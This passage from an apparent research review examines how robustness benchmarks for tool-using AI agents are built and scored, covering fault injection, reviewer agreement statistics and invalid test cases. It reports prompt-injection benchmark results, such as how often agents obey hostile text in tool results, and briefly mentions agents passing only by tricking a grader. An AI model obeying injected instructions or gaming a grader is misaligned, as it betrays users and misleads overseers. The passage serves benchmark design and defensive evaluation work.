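*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports how often agents encountered the injected text separately from how often they then resisted it. GPT-4o-mini encountered text placed in an early tool result in 90–95% of runs, whatever the wording. It resisted in 21% to 72% of those runs, depending on the wording. Claude Haiku resisted in all 11 runs where it encountered the text, but with so few runs, its true rate of obeying could still be over 20%.

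A builder can raise exposure by putting the text where the task requires the agent to look. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes necessary reads, which supply information for an action the task requires, from accidental ones, such as an unrelated email in the same inbox. Any agent that does the task properly will see text in a necessary document, but the document's author may be entitled to influence the result. For example, a biller is entitled to change the amount on its own bill, so an agent that pays the new amount has done nothing wrong. *MetaPI* therefore doesn't count this change as an attack, though it does count text in the bill meant to achieve something beyond the biller's authority.

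Excluding runs without a fault also introduces bias, because agents partly determine whether they encounter one. Iannillo and colleagues placed a fault injector between agents and their tools, and it logged every fault it delivered. Of 450 runs in the fault condition, 55 received no fault. In 26 of these, the injector had selected an intermittent fault that never occurred. In the other 29, the agent made no tool calls. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.3 out of 10 for task completion.

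The average score fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23, when the 55 unexposed runs were included, and by 67%, from 8.15 to 2.72, when they were excluded. Including them dilutes the effect of the faults, but excluding them omits agents that avoided trouble by not using tools. The unexposed runs are also a poor control group because they scored lower than the others even without faults. Reporting both figures with the exposure rate lets readers choose the one that fits their question.

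A test can still be unfair when the agent encounters the fault. Most of the faults in this experiment were permanent error messages that applied to every tool. An agent that encountered one had no working tools left, so much of the 67% may reflect tasks that the agent could solve only from memory.

### Recording that a fault took effect

Without a log of the faults delivered, a builder can't tell whether an agent withstood a fault or the fault never fired, as happened in some early runs of *EnvOS*. Iannillo and colleagues also found from their log that the injector had delivered a different mix of faults than they had specified. Permanent false outputs made up 12.5% of the planned selections but 28.9% of the faults delivered, because the injector selected a fault once and then repeated it on later calls, and agents kept calling tools that appeared to work. A builder who specifies fault rates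 therefore has to say whether they apply to runs or to calls.

If a task offers several equivalent tools, ToolMaze, by Zhu and colleagues, instead attaches the fault to whichever one the agent calls first, so choosing another route doesn't avoid it. ToolMaze also reports a recovery rate, calculated only from runs in which the agent met the fault, beside the success rate over all runs. An agent that fails before reaching the faulty tool lowers the success rate without affecting the recovery rate.

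Mazumder and Lia record the tool responses in a clean run and replay them with one changed. This makes the comparison more controlled because the agent sees identical data up to the fault, though it may make different calls afterwards. They report that the fault took effect in all 120 scenarios.

A log entry proves that the injector acted, but not that the fault affected the run. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded each activation, then compared the faulty run with a clean run of the same input to check for the expected trace. For example, a forced loop had to produce at least three identical calls, and an oversized response had to be more than 1.3 times as large as the clean one. When a trace was missing, they repaired the injector instead of discarding the case.

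Their comparison also shows that a fault can fire without a visible effect. They delayed messages between agents by about 15 seconds, but the measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower because the receiving agent's own working time varied. A result of "no effect" could therefore mean that the system tolerated the delay or that other variation hid it. A tracing tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks the affected step as faulted, which makes such delays easier to locate.

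The log should also record each error exactly as the agent received it. Woo and colleagues kept the wording of an error notice constant and changed its place in the conversation. Llama models showed a severe tendency to stop when the failed call was removed from the history. Keeping the call and adding the notice as a new turn avoided this. Two harnesses that deliver the same fault differently can therefore give one model different robustness scores.

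In SSCBench, a fault counts as triggered only if the change took effect and the agent received the false response. Both happened in 1,189 of the 1,191 runs. He et al. also require the agent to have used the affected fact. They separately report the five runs in which it never did, because an agent that had no occasion to repeat a false report can't be said to have resisted it.

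## Review by people and by language models

Programs can confirm that a payee is unchanged or that a fault took effect. Test builders rely on people, language models, or both in turn for questions that programs can't settle, such as whether "trip" still means the flight the passenger had in mind, or whether anyone would notice that a request for a report no longer specifies a format.

### Reading a case and performing it

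Most reviewers read the clean case and the changed case, then use a list of criteria to mark the change as acceptable or flawed. Liu and colleagues set three criteria for the task pairs in AgentAbstain. An agent must be able to complete the normal task with the tools provided, the altered task must contain a genuine reason to stop, and the agent's standing instructions must not hint at whether to complete the task or stop.

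*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) edits questions and their source documents, for example by adding a second, conflicting revenue figure, to test whether a language model declines when it should. Its list of review criteria is longer. A case passes only if the edit follows its instructions, has the intended severity, creates the intended kind of uncertainty, reads naturally, and leaves the expected response correct. An edit that departs from its instructions fails even if the result would be a fair test, so the review probably rejects somewhat more cases than fairness requires.

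A reader can see that a date is missing, but not that the flight search returns an empty page for 5 March.

Reviewers who have just read the original request know what the rewrite is supposed to mean, so they may not notice a missing detail. For example, if the rewrite drops "morning" and asks only for "the 5 March departure", they may fill in the word themselves. A test builder could avoid this by showing some reviewers only the rewrite and asking what result they would deliver. If their answers differ from what the grader expects, the rewrite has probably lost information the task needs.

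Having people perform the task is a stricter test. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate websites and phone apps under 42 kinds of disturbance, such as cookie banners, tiny text and incoming calls. In a pilot study, annotators carried out a stratified subset of the tasks under these disturbances before rating agents' runs on the same tasks. They completed every task within ten steps, the same limit agents had. The order helps because an annotator who has just tried to close a banner knows whether it can be closed.

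The description of the pilot doesn't give the size of the subset or identify the annotators. The subset covered all four categories of disturbance, but the description doesn't list which of the 42 kinds it included. That list would be useful because a few kinds, including incoming calls and pop-up notifications, reduced agents' success by as much as 100%. A success rate of zero could mean that the agents are fragile or that the task is impossible. If a person could complete the task despite the call, that would rule out the second explanation.

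One of the seven agents in *RealGUINoise* works from text and tool output, without screenshots. A person who closes a banner by looking at the screen therefore has not shown that this agent could find the button.

### Who the reviewers were and what they found

Besides the *RealGUINoise* pilot, three of the projects give detailed accounts of human review.

| Project | Reviewers | Material | Result |
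|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first round | Three of the authors | 100 task pairs | 96, 94 and 98 well designed; all three agreed on 89 |
| Liu and colleagues, second round | Three people who were not authors | 40 other pairs | 37, 38 and 37 well designed; all three agreed on 39 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | One expert in computational linguistics | 180 cases from each of two benchmarks | 93.1% and 88.3% passed |
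| He and colleagues | Three reviewers and an adjudicator | 120 runs with injected faults | Near-complete agreement on most labels |

The first row describes a benchmark that its reviewers had already repaired. Before the formal review, the same three authors checked at least three rounds of 100 pairs each. They found changes that never took effect, ambiguous instructions and system prompts that hinted at the right behavior, and they corrected the program that generated the tasks. By the formal review, they had removed most of the problems they knew how to recognize.

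The outsiders were somewhat harsher, rejecting three of 40 pairs by majority vote, while the authors rejected one of 100. If the four rejected pairs had been scattered at random among all 140, at least three would have landed in the outsiders' sample about 7% of the time, so the difference could be chance. Still, I would expect a difference in this direction, because an author who knows a task's intended meaning can easily overlook a different reading.

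The result also depends on how the builder combines the votes. Discarding every pair that any author objected to would remove 11 of the 100 pairs in the authors' sample, while following the majority would remove 1. In the outsiders' sample, both rules remove the same three pairs.

Muhamed and colleagues do not state whether their expert was an author. Only one person did the audit, so it is impossible to tell how much the verdicts depend on that person's standards. Failures were most common among edits meant to make a question ambiguous, where judgement matters most. Of these edits, 88.3% passed in one benchmark and 83.3% in the other, compared with 96.7% and 93.3% of edits that introduced a contradiction.

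He and colleagues have the most careful protocol, although they also do not say whether the reviewers were authors. The reviewers judged the fault cases without seeing the agents' results. After the final review, the team replaced 16 of the cases it had first selected for the fault in which an order lists the wrong product option. The replaced cases had looked acceptable earlier, which suggests that a single reading is not enough.

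Three reviewers practiced on five examples and then independently labelled the same 120 runs. They did not know which model had produced a run, which experimental condition it came from or how the automatic system had labelled it. When all three agreed, their label stood. Any disagreement went to a fourth person, even when the vote was two to one. This takes more work than a majority vote, but the final label can still reflect something that only one reviewer noticed.

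### When agreement statistics mislead

Two reviewers who approve almost everything will agree almost all the time, even if neither has read the cases. Agreement statistics try to correct for this. The usual one, kappa, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

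In the authors' review of AgentAbstain, the reviewers gave 300 ratings, 12 of which marked a pair as flawed. That is 4%, so two random ratings would match with probability

Pₑ = 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.923.

On 89 pairs all three reviewers agreed. On each of the other 11, only one of the three possible pairings of reviewers agreed. This gives

Pₒ = (89 + 11/3)/100 = 0.927,

and κ is only 0.045, although the reviewers agreed nearly 93% of the time. (Liu and colleagues write that a single author objected to each disputed pair, but 12 flaw marks on 11 pairs require one pair to have two.)

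Liu and colleagues attribute the low value to lopsided labels, a well-known weakness of kappa, and prefer a statistic called Gwet's AC1. AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, one of which makes up a share π of the ratings, it uses

Pₑ = 2π(1 − π),

which is small when one label dominates. Here Pₑ is 0.077 and AC1 is 0.921.

Lopsided labels only partly explain the authors' low κ. The outsiders' labels were nearly as lopsided, with 8 of 120 ratings (6.7%) marked as flawed, but their κ was 0.866 because they objected to the same pairs. All three rejected two pairs, and two of them rejected a third. The authors' 12 flaw marks were spread over 11 pairs, so one author's objection hardly predicted another's. Their low κ therefore reflects real disagreement about which pairs were flawed, which AC1 mostly hides, since it was above 0.9 in both rounds.

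Kappa is unstable when there are so few objections. If the outsiders' eight objections had fallen on eight different pairs, kappa would have been −0.07 instead of 0.866. It is clearest to publish how many cases received zero, one, two or three objections, which lets readers calculate any statistic they like.

Wu and colleagues report that their automatic judge agreed with the human consensus on 94.44% of task outcomes (κ = 0.8835) and 97.22% of safety verdicts (κ = 0.8421). The safety verdicts can have higher agreement but lower κ if their labels are more unevenly split. A sample of 36 runs would reproduce all four figures if the outcome labels split about 14 to 22 and the safety labels about 4 to 32. Each disagreement would then lower κ more for safety because chance agreement is higher.

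Kappa is easier to interpret when reviewers reject a substantial share of cases. In *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators checked new tasks for clarity, feasibility and solvability, and reached κ = 0.84. The full process, which also included automatic checks and replay, kept 1,500 of 2,100 candidates, so the annotators probably saw a fair number of bad ones.

Even perfect agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right. If three people read a case without trying the search tool, they will all approve it and miss that the tool doesn't work.

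### How many cases to review

Suppose a share p of the cases is invalid, and a reviewer who never makes mistakes checks n cases chosen at random. The probability of finding no invalid case is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, which is about 3/n.

| Cases reviewed, none invalid | Invalid rate still possible | Chance of a clean result if 2% are invalid |
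|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 55% |
| 100 | about 3% | 13% |
| 180 | about 1.7% | 3% |
| 300 | about 1% | 0.2% |

Finding no problems in a review of 30 cases is only weak evidence that the rest are sound. If the annotators in the *RealGUINoise* pilot performed 36 tasks, the number that fits their agreement figures, up to about 8% of the benchmark's cases could still be impossible.

In the *RefusalBench* audits, about 12 of 180 cases failed in the first benchmark, which is compatible with a true failure rate of roughly 4 to 12%. In the second, the expert rejected 21 of 180 cases, which is compatible with a rate of roughly 8 to 17%.

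These calculations assume that the reviewer catches every invalid case. If reviewers notice only 60% of them, a clean result on 180 cases is consistent with an invalid rate of up to about 2.8%, not 1.7%. The calculations also assume that faults are scattered at random, which is often false for perturbed cases because one faulty rule can damage every case it is applied to. A sample of 36 tasks misses at least six of 42 kinds of disturbance, and any of those could break every task it is applied to.

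Sampling from every kind of edit avoids that gap. Muhamed and colleagues drew ten cases from each of their 18 combinations of edit type and severity. Ten cases are enough to expose a rule that nearly always fails, but even if all ten pass, the failure rate within that combination could still be as high as about 26%.

The uncertainty shrinks when the benchmark is small and reviewers cover much of it. Liu and colleagues reviewed 140 of their 263 pairs, leaving only 123 unexamined. For a few hundred cases, reviewing all of them may take less work than arguing about the sample.

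### Language models as reviewers

Reading every case takes a lot of work when a program can generate thousands, so many builders have a language model do it, as Xu and colleagues do with AgentPerturb's four-check verifier. The verifier did not write the edit and is instructed not to repair it. Where a benchmark has its own validators, they handle schema checks and test runs. The verifier also has to confirm that information sources outside the edit are unchanged, byte for byte, which a program could do more reliably.

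Xu and colleagues do not report a human audit of the accepted cases, the name of the verifier model, or its rejection rate. They inspected 30 failed runs by hand to study how agents behave, not to check whether the cases were fair.

Their procedure makes the missing error rate more important, because they replace each rejected edit with a new attempt. Let b be the share of attempts that are invalid, m the probability that the verifier accepts an invalid one, and a the probability that it accepts a valid one. The share of accepted cases that are invalid is then

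bm / (bm + (1 − b)a).

If the verifier accepts 20% of invalid edits and 90% of valid ones, 2.4% of accepted edits are invalid when a tenth of attempts are invalid. The share rises to 34% when seven tenths of attempts are invalid. Xu and colleagues required one case from each of 12 families for every task, whether or not the family suited the task. When a fair edit is hard to find, the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts one, so the accepted edit is more likely to be invalid.

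*RefusalBench* directly measures what gets past model reviewers. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro) generated edits, and then each reviewed every edit. Muhamed and colleagues kept an edit only if all four models approved it. People audited cases after this filter, and 7% and 12% of the cases that the models had approved failed the audit. These models are much weaker than those available in late 2026. A current panel might do better, but a builder would have to repeat the measurement to find out.

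Liu and colleagues used reviewing models from a different family than the generating model, and one reviewer searched for counterexamples to the claim that the agent should stop. A program also replayed the normal version of each task. After these checks and the team's repairs, people still rejected four of 140 pairs, or 3%, by majority vote. The two projects used different criteria, so the gap between 3% and 12% does not show how much any one safeguard helped.

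Model reviewers also raise false alarms. He and colleagues gave a language model the record of a run, a description of the false report and what would contradict it, and asked whether the agent had relied on the report. Of the 20 runs it judged in which the agent had not relied on the report, the model wrongly answered yes for 16. It made this mistake on only 5 of 32 clean runs. It seems to have detected that something in the run was wrong and concluded that the agent had been fooled. A reviewer with the same tendency would reject fair perturbed tests because they look damaged.

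*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested model judges on runs by agents that write research reports. The researchers planted one error in a copy of each run and had a judge score both versions. Two annotators with graduate training in language processing confirmed each planted error. A judge was correct only if it scored the original higher. The best judge did so for 45.7% of errors in reasoning, 54.5% of errors in tool use and 47.5% of errors in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so these figures can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss, but they show that judges often didn't give the flawed version a lower score. The judges assessed runs rather than tasks, but noticing one wrong sentence in a long record is similar to noticing that an edit has changed one constraint.

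### Shared blind spots

Requiring several models to agree helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of candidate edits are invalid and a panel of four models approves half of the valid ones. If each model independently missed 20% of the invalid edits, all four would miss only 0.16% of them, and about 0.2% of the accepted edits would be invalid. For 12% of the accepted edits to be invalid, as in the second *RefusalBench* audit, the panel would have to miss about 10% of the invalid edits. Independent reviewers would do so only if each missed 56%. Either the models were individually poor reviewers or they tended to overlook the same flaws, and the audit doesn't show which. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that unanimous approval cannot guard against a blind spot that all the models share.

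Review is most likely to miss a changed task when the same model writes and checks the edit. A model that replaces "cheapest" with "cheap" when paraphrasing a task will probably accept the change when reviewing it. In the *RefusalBench* data for single documents, models approved an average of 91.0% of their own edits and 82.1% of edits by other models, although Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite bias. People who review benchmark tasks they wrote themselves face the same difficulty.

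Muhamed and colleagues also found κ as low as 0.061 between reviewing models and took this as evidence that the models apply very different standards, which would make shared mistakes less likely. But approval rates this high can bring κ near zero, the same problem that affected AgentAbstain. Models that disagree about which valid cases to reject may also still miss the same invalid ones.

A more direct test is to plant invalid cases among the candidates without telling the reviewers. A builder could swap a payee, remove a required date that nobody can supply, or disable every route to the goal, then count how many of these cases each reviewer approves. If two models each miss 10 of 50 planted cases and their mistakes are independent, they should both miss about two of the same cases. If they both miss the same nine, the second model catches only one case that the first missed. Giving the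 same cases to human reviewers would test the assumption that people judge them better than models do.

Planted flaws are probably more obvious than the ones a generator produces by accident, so a builder still needs people to review a random sample of the real cases. That sample should include both accepted and rejected cases.

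## How invalid cases change the measured score

Reviewers rarely catch every invalid case. The resulting error in the measured drop depends on how many remain and how often agents pass them.

### The size of the error

The earlier formula for the measured drop, (c − p) + qp, covers only invalid cases that nobody can pass. If an agent passes invalid cases at a rate r, and v is the share of perturbed cases that are invalid, the formula becomes

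measured drop = (c − p) + v(p − r).

As before, c is the success rate on clean cases and p the rate on valid perturbed ones. The error in the measured drop is v, the share of perturbed cases that are invalid, times the gap in success rate between valid and invalid cases. Suppose c is 80%, p is 76%, and one perturbed case in ten has no solution. The agent then passes 0.9 × 76% = 68.4% of all perturbed cases. The measured drop is 11.6 points and the true drop is 4, so the unsolvable cases account for nearly two thirds of the measured drop.

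The error matters most when the true drop is small. If the agent had passed only 40% of the valid perturbed cases, the true drop would have been 40 points. With the same tenth of cases unsolvable, the measured drop would have been 44 points, and few readers would have drawn a different conclusion.

The error is negative when the invalid cases are easier than the valid ones. If the agent passed 76% of the valid cases and 96% of the invalid 10%, the error would be 0.1 × (76 − 96) = −2 points, and the measured drop would be 2 points instead of 4.

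Invalid cases can also change which of two agents looks more robust. In an invented example, agent A passes 80% of clean cases and 76% of valid perturbed ones, while agent B passes 50% and 40%.

| Share of cases with no solution | Measured drop, agent A | Measured drop, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| 20% | 19.2 | 18.0 |

When a fifth of the perturbed cases are unsolvable, the more robust agent can have the larger measured drop in success. Dividing perturbed success by clean success avoids this reversal, because unsolvable cases multiply both agents' ratios by the same factor, 1 − v, where v is the share of perturbed cases that are unsolvable. The ratio is less reliable when the agents pass invalid cases at different rates.

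The ratio m/c also limits the share of unsolvable cases in a benchmark, where c is an agent's success rate on the clean cases and m is its success rate over all perturbed cases. If a perturbation never helps on valid cases, and the unsolvable cases are otherwise typical, their share is at most 1 − m/c, the fraction of its clean score that the agent loses. The agent that loses least gives the tightest limit. In AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues gave the same perturbed cases to ten models. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its clean score and GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7%, so unsolvable cases probably account for no more than about a quarter of the average loss of 21.8%. On Toolathlon, the smallest loss was 11.6%, for Claude Opus 5, so unsolvable cases could account for nearly half of the average loss of 26.4%.

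These limits are rough because each benchmark contributed only 25 tasks, so a few lucky runs would shift them. They also apply only to cases that no model can pass, so they don't account for an ambiguous request that half the models happen to interpret correctly.

Dividing the measured success rate m by 1 − v, where v is the share of unsolvable cases, corrects the score, but reviewing a sample rarely gives a precise enough estimate of v. If reviewers find 10 unsolvable cases in a random 100, the true share could reasonably be from about 5% to 18%. With m at 68.4%, success on the valid cases would then be between 72% and 83%. If the clean rate is 80%, the true drop could be 8 points or zero. Finding and removing the unsolvable cases takes more work but gives a much more useful answer.

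### Two repaired benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues repaired two benchmarks for prompt injection and measured how the scores changed. In AgentDojo, the hostile text sometimes replaced data that the task needed. In one task, it overwrote the items and amounts on a bill, so an agent that ignored the hostile text still could not pay the right sum. They moved the text so it no longer erased such data. They also replaced graders that rejected correct work, including one that counted messages in an inbox.

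After both repairs, GPT-4o completed 72.2% of users' tasks under attack, up from 60.9%. Each figure is uncertain by nearly 3 points. If the faulty cases had all been certain failures and, once repaired, were as hard as the rest, they would have made up about 16% of the original benchmark (1 − 60.9/72.2).

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report one figure for the two repairs together, although the faults have different effects. Every agent fails when the insertion erases the amount on a bill, but the strict inbox check fails only agents that send something extra. A researcher could measure the effect of the new graders alone by applying them to the old runs, if the stored records contain the details needed for grading.

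Erased data can make a defence look worse than it is. If it makes 16% of cases impossible to solve, even a perfect defence cannot raise success above 84%, and a reader might blame the defence for the missing 16 points.

Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful if the agent uses a tool that the attacker controls. The benchmark added such tools to the small set available at each step, even when the agent had not selected them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose freely from the full set, which still contained the attacker's tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Adding the attacker's tools at each step also lowered the measured success on users' tasks, because the benchmark gives no credit for the user's task once an attacker's tool has run.

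The higher figure measures how often GPT-4o uses a malicious tool that somebody has already placed among the few it has for a job, which matters to anyone who installs tools from strangers. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues object that an injection test should measure whether hostile text changes the agent's choices, and here the benchmark had overridden those choices.

### The same runs, scored again

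Researchers usually rerun the agents after repairing a benchmark, so some of the change in score may be due to chance. Shahriyar and colleagues avoided this by storing 14,336 runs and scoring the same runs under different validity rules. The runs came from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each of which attempted every case under two prompts.

A task counts as attacked if the agent reached the attacker's goal on at least one case that the rule admits. The table gives the number of attacked tasks out of 64 with the ordinary prompt. The threshold rule is the closeness rule with MiniLM's cosine distance.

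| Model | Threshold rule | Threshold and contract | Contract only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Mistral | 64 | 26 | 48 |
| Qwen3 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Granite | 64 | 46 | 61 |

Under the threshold rule, Mistral seemed vulnerable on all 64 tasks. On 38 of them, its only counted failures were on payee swaps and similar changes to the task, which are invalid under the contract. Excluding those cases left 26 vulnerable tasks. The threshold had also excluded more than half of the valid hostile notes. When Shahriyar and colleagues dropped the threshold and counted all the valid notes, the number of vulnerable tasks rose to 48.

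The original score was 16 tasks too high, but removing the invalid cases without changing the threshold made it 22 tasks too low. Correcting a benchmark therefore requires checking for cases the old rule wrongly excluded as well as those it wrongly included.

The correction also reveals differences between models. Mistral was vulnerable on fewer tasks than the others, and the evidence suggests this isn't just because it was less capable. It completed only 54 of the 64 clean tasks, but the attacks succeeded on 40 of those 54 (74%), almost the same rate as on all 64 (75%).

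Resampling the tasks gives a 95% confidence interval of 50 to 67 percentage points for the fall from 64 to 26. This interval does not account for the researchers' choice to plant two swaps in each task. A benchmark with fewer swaps would have misled readers less, so the size of the fall is not an estimate of the error in published scores.

### When a total hides the error

Invalid cases raised Qwen2.5's attack success rate per case, even though its score was 64 under every rule. With the transport distance, the threshold admitted 450 valid notes and 128 invalid swaps. Qwen2.5 reached the attacker's goal on 206 of the notes and all 128 swaps, so its attack success rate per case was 58% with the swaps and 46% without them.

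The formula for the measured drop also works here, with the sign reversed. Swaps made up 22% of the cases, and their success rate was 54 points higher than the notes' rate, which gives an error of 12 points. This error did not change the task count because every task still had at least one successful valid attack.

Counts of this kind fill up quickly. If each of k attempts on a task succeeds independently with probability s, at least one succeeds with probability

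1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

The threshold let through about seven valid notes per task. If each note succeeds 28% of the time, the formula predicts that 90% of tasks will count as attacked. Qwen3 had that success rate per note when its prompt warned it not to trust notes in records, and 59 of its 64 tasks (92%) counted as attacked.

The saturated total also hid what the warning did. Under the threshold rule with transport distance, each model had 64 attacked tasks both with and without the warning, so the warning seemed to have no effect. On the 450 valid notes, the warning cut successful attacks from 184 to 126 on Qwen3 and from 181 to 135 on Granite, but raised them from 206 to 227 on Qwen2.5 and from 82 to 105 on Mistral.

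A score that counts the best of several attempts can understate or overstate how much a perturbation hurts an agent. RealGUINoise (Wu et al.) counts a task as completed if at least one of three runs succeeds, and reports relative drops of 13.8% to 78.6% across seven agents. Suppose interface noise lowers an agent's chance of success in a single run from 80% to 60% on every task. Its best-of-three score falls only from 99% to 94%. If the chance falls from 30% to 15%, the score falls from 66% to 39%, so a 15-point loss per run becomes a 27-point loss in the score. Publishing the single-run rates as well would let readers see the loss per run.

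### Removing too much

Deleting every case that no model solved, in order to remove the impossible ones, biases the score in the opposite direction. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a set of tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal. Of its 639 scored tasks, 125 had no legitimate pass by any agent. They checked these 125 tasks using runs of the saved solution, empty submissions, attempts to trick the grader, and records of earlier runs.

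| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The saved solution passes, and no other fault appeared | 78 |
| The saved solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents can pass only by tricking the grader | 4 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

Two tasks show why a score of zero needs investigating. Agents failed the first task 33 times, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens, although its saved solution passes. On the second, all 18 attempts ended in infrastructure failures before the agent had done any real work.

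Deleting all 125 tasks would remove 78 that appear to be valid. That number is somewhat uncertain because the evidence for 53 of them includes only one run of the saved solution. All 125 are clean tasks that people wrote for a benchmark. Unsolved tasks could be invalid more often when they are perturbed cases that a program generated.

Deleting valid pairs because no model passes the perturbed version can greatly change a robustness score. Suppose a test has 100 valid pairs, and an agent passes 80 of the clean versions and 76 of the perturbed ones. Ten of the perturbed cases are so hard that no model passes them, though the agent passes 8 of their clean versions. If the builder deletes those ten pairs, the agent has passed 72 of 90 clean cases (80%) and 76 of 90 perturbed ones (84%), so a true drop of 4 points is measured as a gain of 4. Deleting the clean versions along with the perturbed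 ones doesn't prevent this, because the filter removes the pairs on which the perturbation lowered the agent's score most.

A low pass rate is also weak evidence that a case is faulty. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a person perform each of 2,910 short tasks on web pages twice, and corrected any that were broken. For nine kinds of interface element, the person needed two steps or fewer, but agents passed less than 60% of the tasks. Agents passed only 24% of those that involved resizing table columns. Discarding the cases that most agents fail would have removed some of the clearest examples of agents' weaknesses from the benchmark.

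Other builders filter the clean tasks before perturbing them. For *Drift-Bench*, which tests agents on flawed requests, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept a task only if at least two of three moderately capable models completed the original version. They argue that later failures therefore cannot be due to unsolvable tasks. The filter shows that the clean tasks are solvable, but it favours easier tasks and provides no evidence that the perturbed versions are solvable. Some of the edits change the user's goal or a value in the request, and the simulated user can restore the original intent if the agent asks. In one comparison, agents could not ask, so some of those cases may have had no fair solution unless the agent could find the original value elsewhere.

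A builder can test whether a filter has skewed the benchmark by looking at what it removed. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over workplace documents, discards tasks that all three models in a panel solve. To check that these tasks weren't easy only for the panel, *AGORA* tested two strong outside models on 102 of them. Those models solved 92% and 95% of the discarded tasks, but only 59% and 50% of the tasks that remained. The same check would work for cases that no model solved. A stronger model or a person could try them, and any case solved legitimately would be valid and could be restored.

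A filter like *AGORA*'s would be a mistake in a robustness test because it would remove the cases in which the perturbation did no harm. The measured drop in score would then be too large.

Filters based on content can also be biased. *RealSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on realistic user requests, kept 381 of 1,229 candidate tasks and excluded most of the others because they lacked some category of information that the benchmark requires. To check whether this filtering had skewed the sample, the paper compared the kept and excluded tasks by one model's success rate on the original descriptions, the size of the patches, and the spread across software projects. The kept tasks were no easier or smaller, and they were spread more evenly. The web framework Django accounted for 22.5% of the excluded tasks, while no project accounted for more than 12.3% of the kept ones. The check took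 only three runs of one model on the original tasks.

### Valid cases that are harder for everyone

Even when every case is valid, a drop in score may show only that the perturbed task takes more work. One way to check is to have people do the task too. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and altered how the sites respond. In one version, some buttons and links need a double click instead of the usual single click, and a notice on the page says so. Another version has the same rule but no notice, though a single click only selects the item, which gives an attentive user a hint.

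A run's score is the share of intermediate and final checks it passes. The step counts are averages over the eight models and over the human participants, who were computer science graduate students.

| Version | Agents' score | Agents' steps | People's score | People's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54% | 62 | 100% | 7.0 |
| Double click, with notice | 31% | 87 | 100% | 7.8 |
| Double click, no notice | 26% | 91 | 100% | 7.7 |

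The human scores show that people can complete the tasks under both versions of the rule with less than one extra step. Missing information explains little of the average drop, since agents lost 23 points even when a notice on the page stated the rule. The notice made more difference to Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 39% with it and 29% without it.

Agents had at most 100 steps, so with an average of 91, many runs must have come close to the limit. More steps would probably not have helped most of them, since at least 96% of runs with either version of the new rule contained the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% on the clean sites. One agent repeated an action 92 times.

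The comparison probably favors people somewhat, because an agent starts every run with no memory of earlier ones, while a student who did several tasks in a row would have learned the rule from the first. A fairer comparison would give each person one task or let the agent keep notes between tasks.

Another perturbation does add work for everyone. When clicks and text entries failed at random 35% of the time, people's average rose from 7.0 steps to 10.3. If every step could fail, someone who retried each failure would need about 7.0/0.65 = 10.8 steps, so nearly all of the increase comes from the perturbation. Bai and colleagues conclude that their perturbations do not fundamentally increase task difficulty. That is convincing for the double clicks but less so for the random failures, which make the task about 50% longer for a careful user.

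How easy a task is for people is a poor guide to how easy it is for agents. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 44% of the computer tasks that should take a person less than half an hour were hard for agents, and only 11% were easy. When people can handle a change and agents can't, the agents have a weakness relative to people, but the result doesn't identify which feature of the change caused the difficulty.

Length is a likely cause of lower scores, because many perturbations add text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened short problems by inserting irrelevant text between the facts and the question. When they extended 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and question exactly for 970 of them, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Inserting blank spaces instead of text also lowered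 accuracy for most of the models and tasks they tested, though Gemini did better on school mathematics with the added spaces. These models are now old.

A control of equal length separates the two effects. Let f be the agent's success rate when the added text is neutral filler of the same length as the perturbation. Then

c − p = (c − f) + (f − p).

The first term is the drop caused by the text's length, and the second is the drop caused by its content. If an agent passes 80% of clean cases, 75% with filler and 70% with irrelevant bookings from other passengers, half of its 10-point drop comes from length. Xu and colleagues found that redundant information lowered performance on APEX-Agents more than missing or incorrect information did, averaged over five models. Without a filler control, we can't tell whether the agents were distracted by the content or did worse because the inputs were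 longer.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by the fewest output tokens used in any legitimate passing run. The median was 24,829 for tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,388 for tasks they passed often. A builder could also compare this figure for the clean and perturbed versions of each task, but only if both have been solved.

Average token use can be misleading. Xu and colleagues found that Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average in successful perturbed runs, but a few very long runs caused the increase, and the median barely changed. If the perturbations had added work to every task, the median would probably have risen too, so the agent seems to have had serious difficulty only occasionally.

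### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a robustness score only if they can see what the researchers left out. A report should include:

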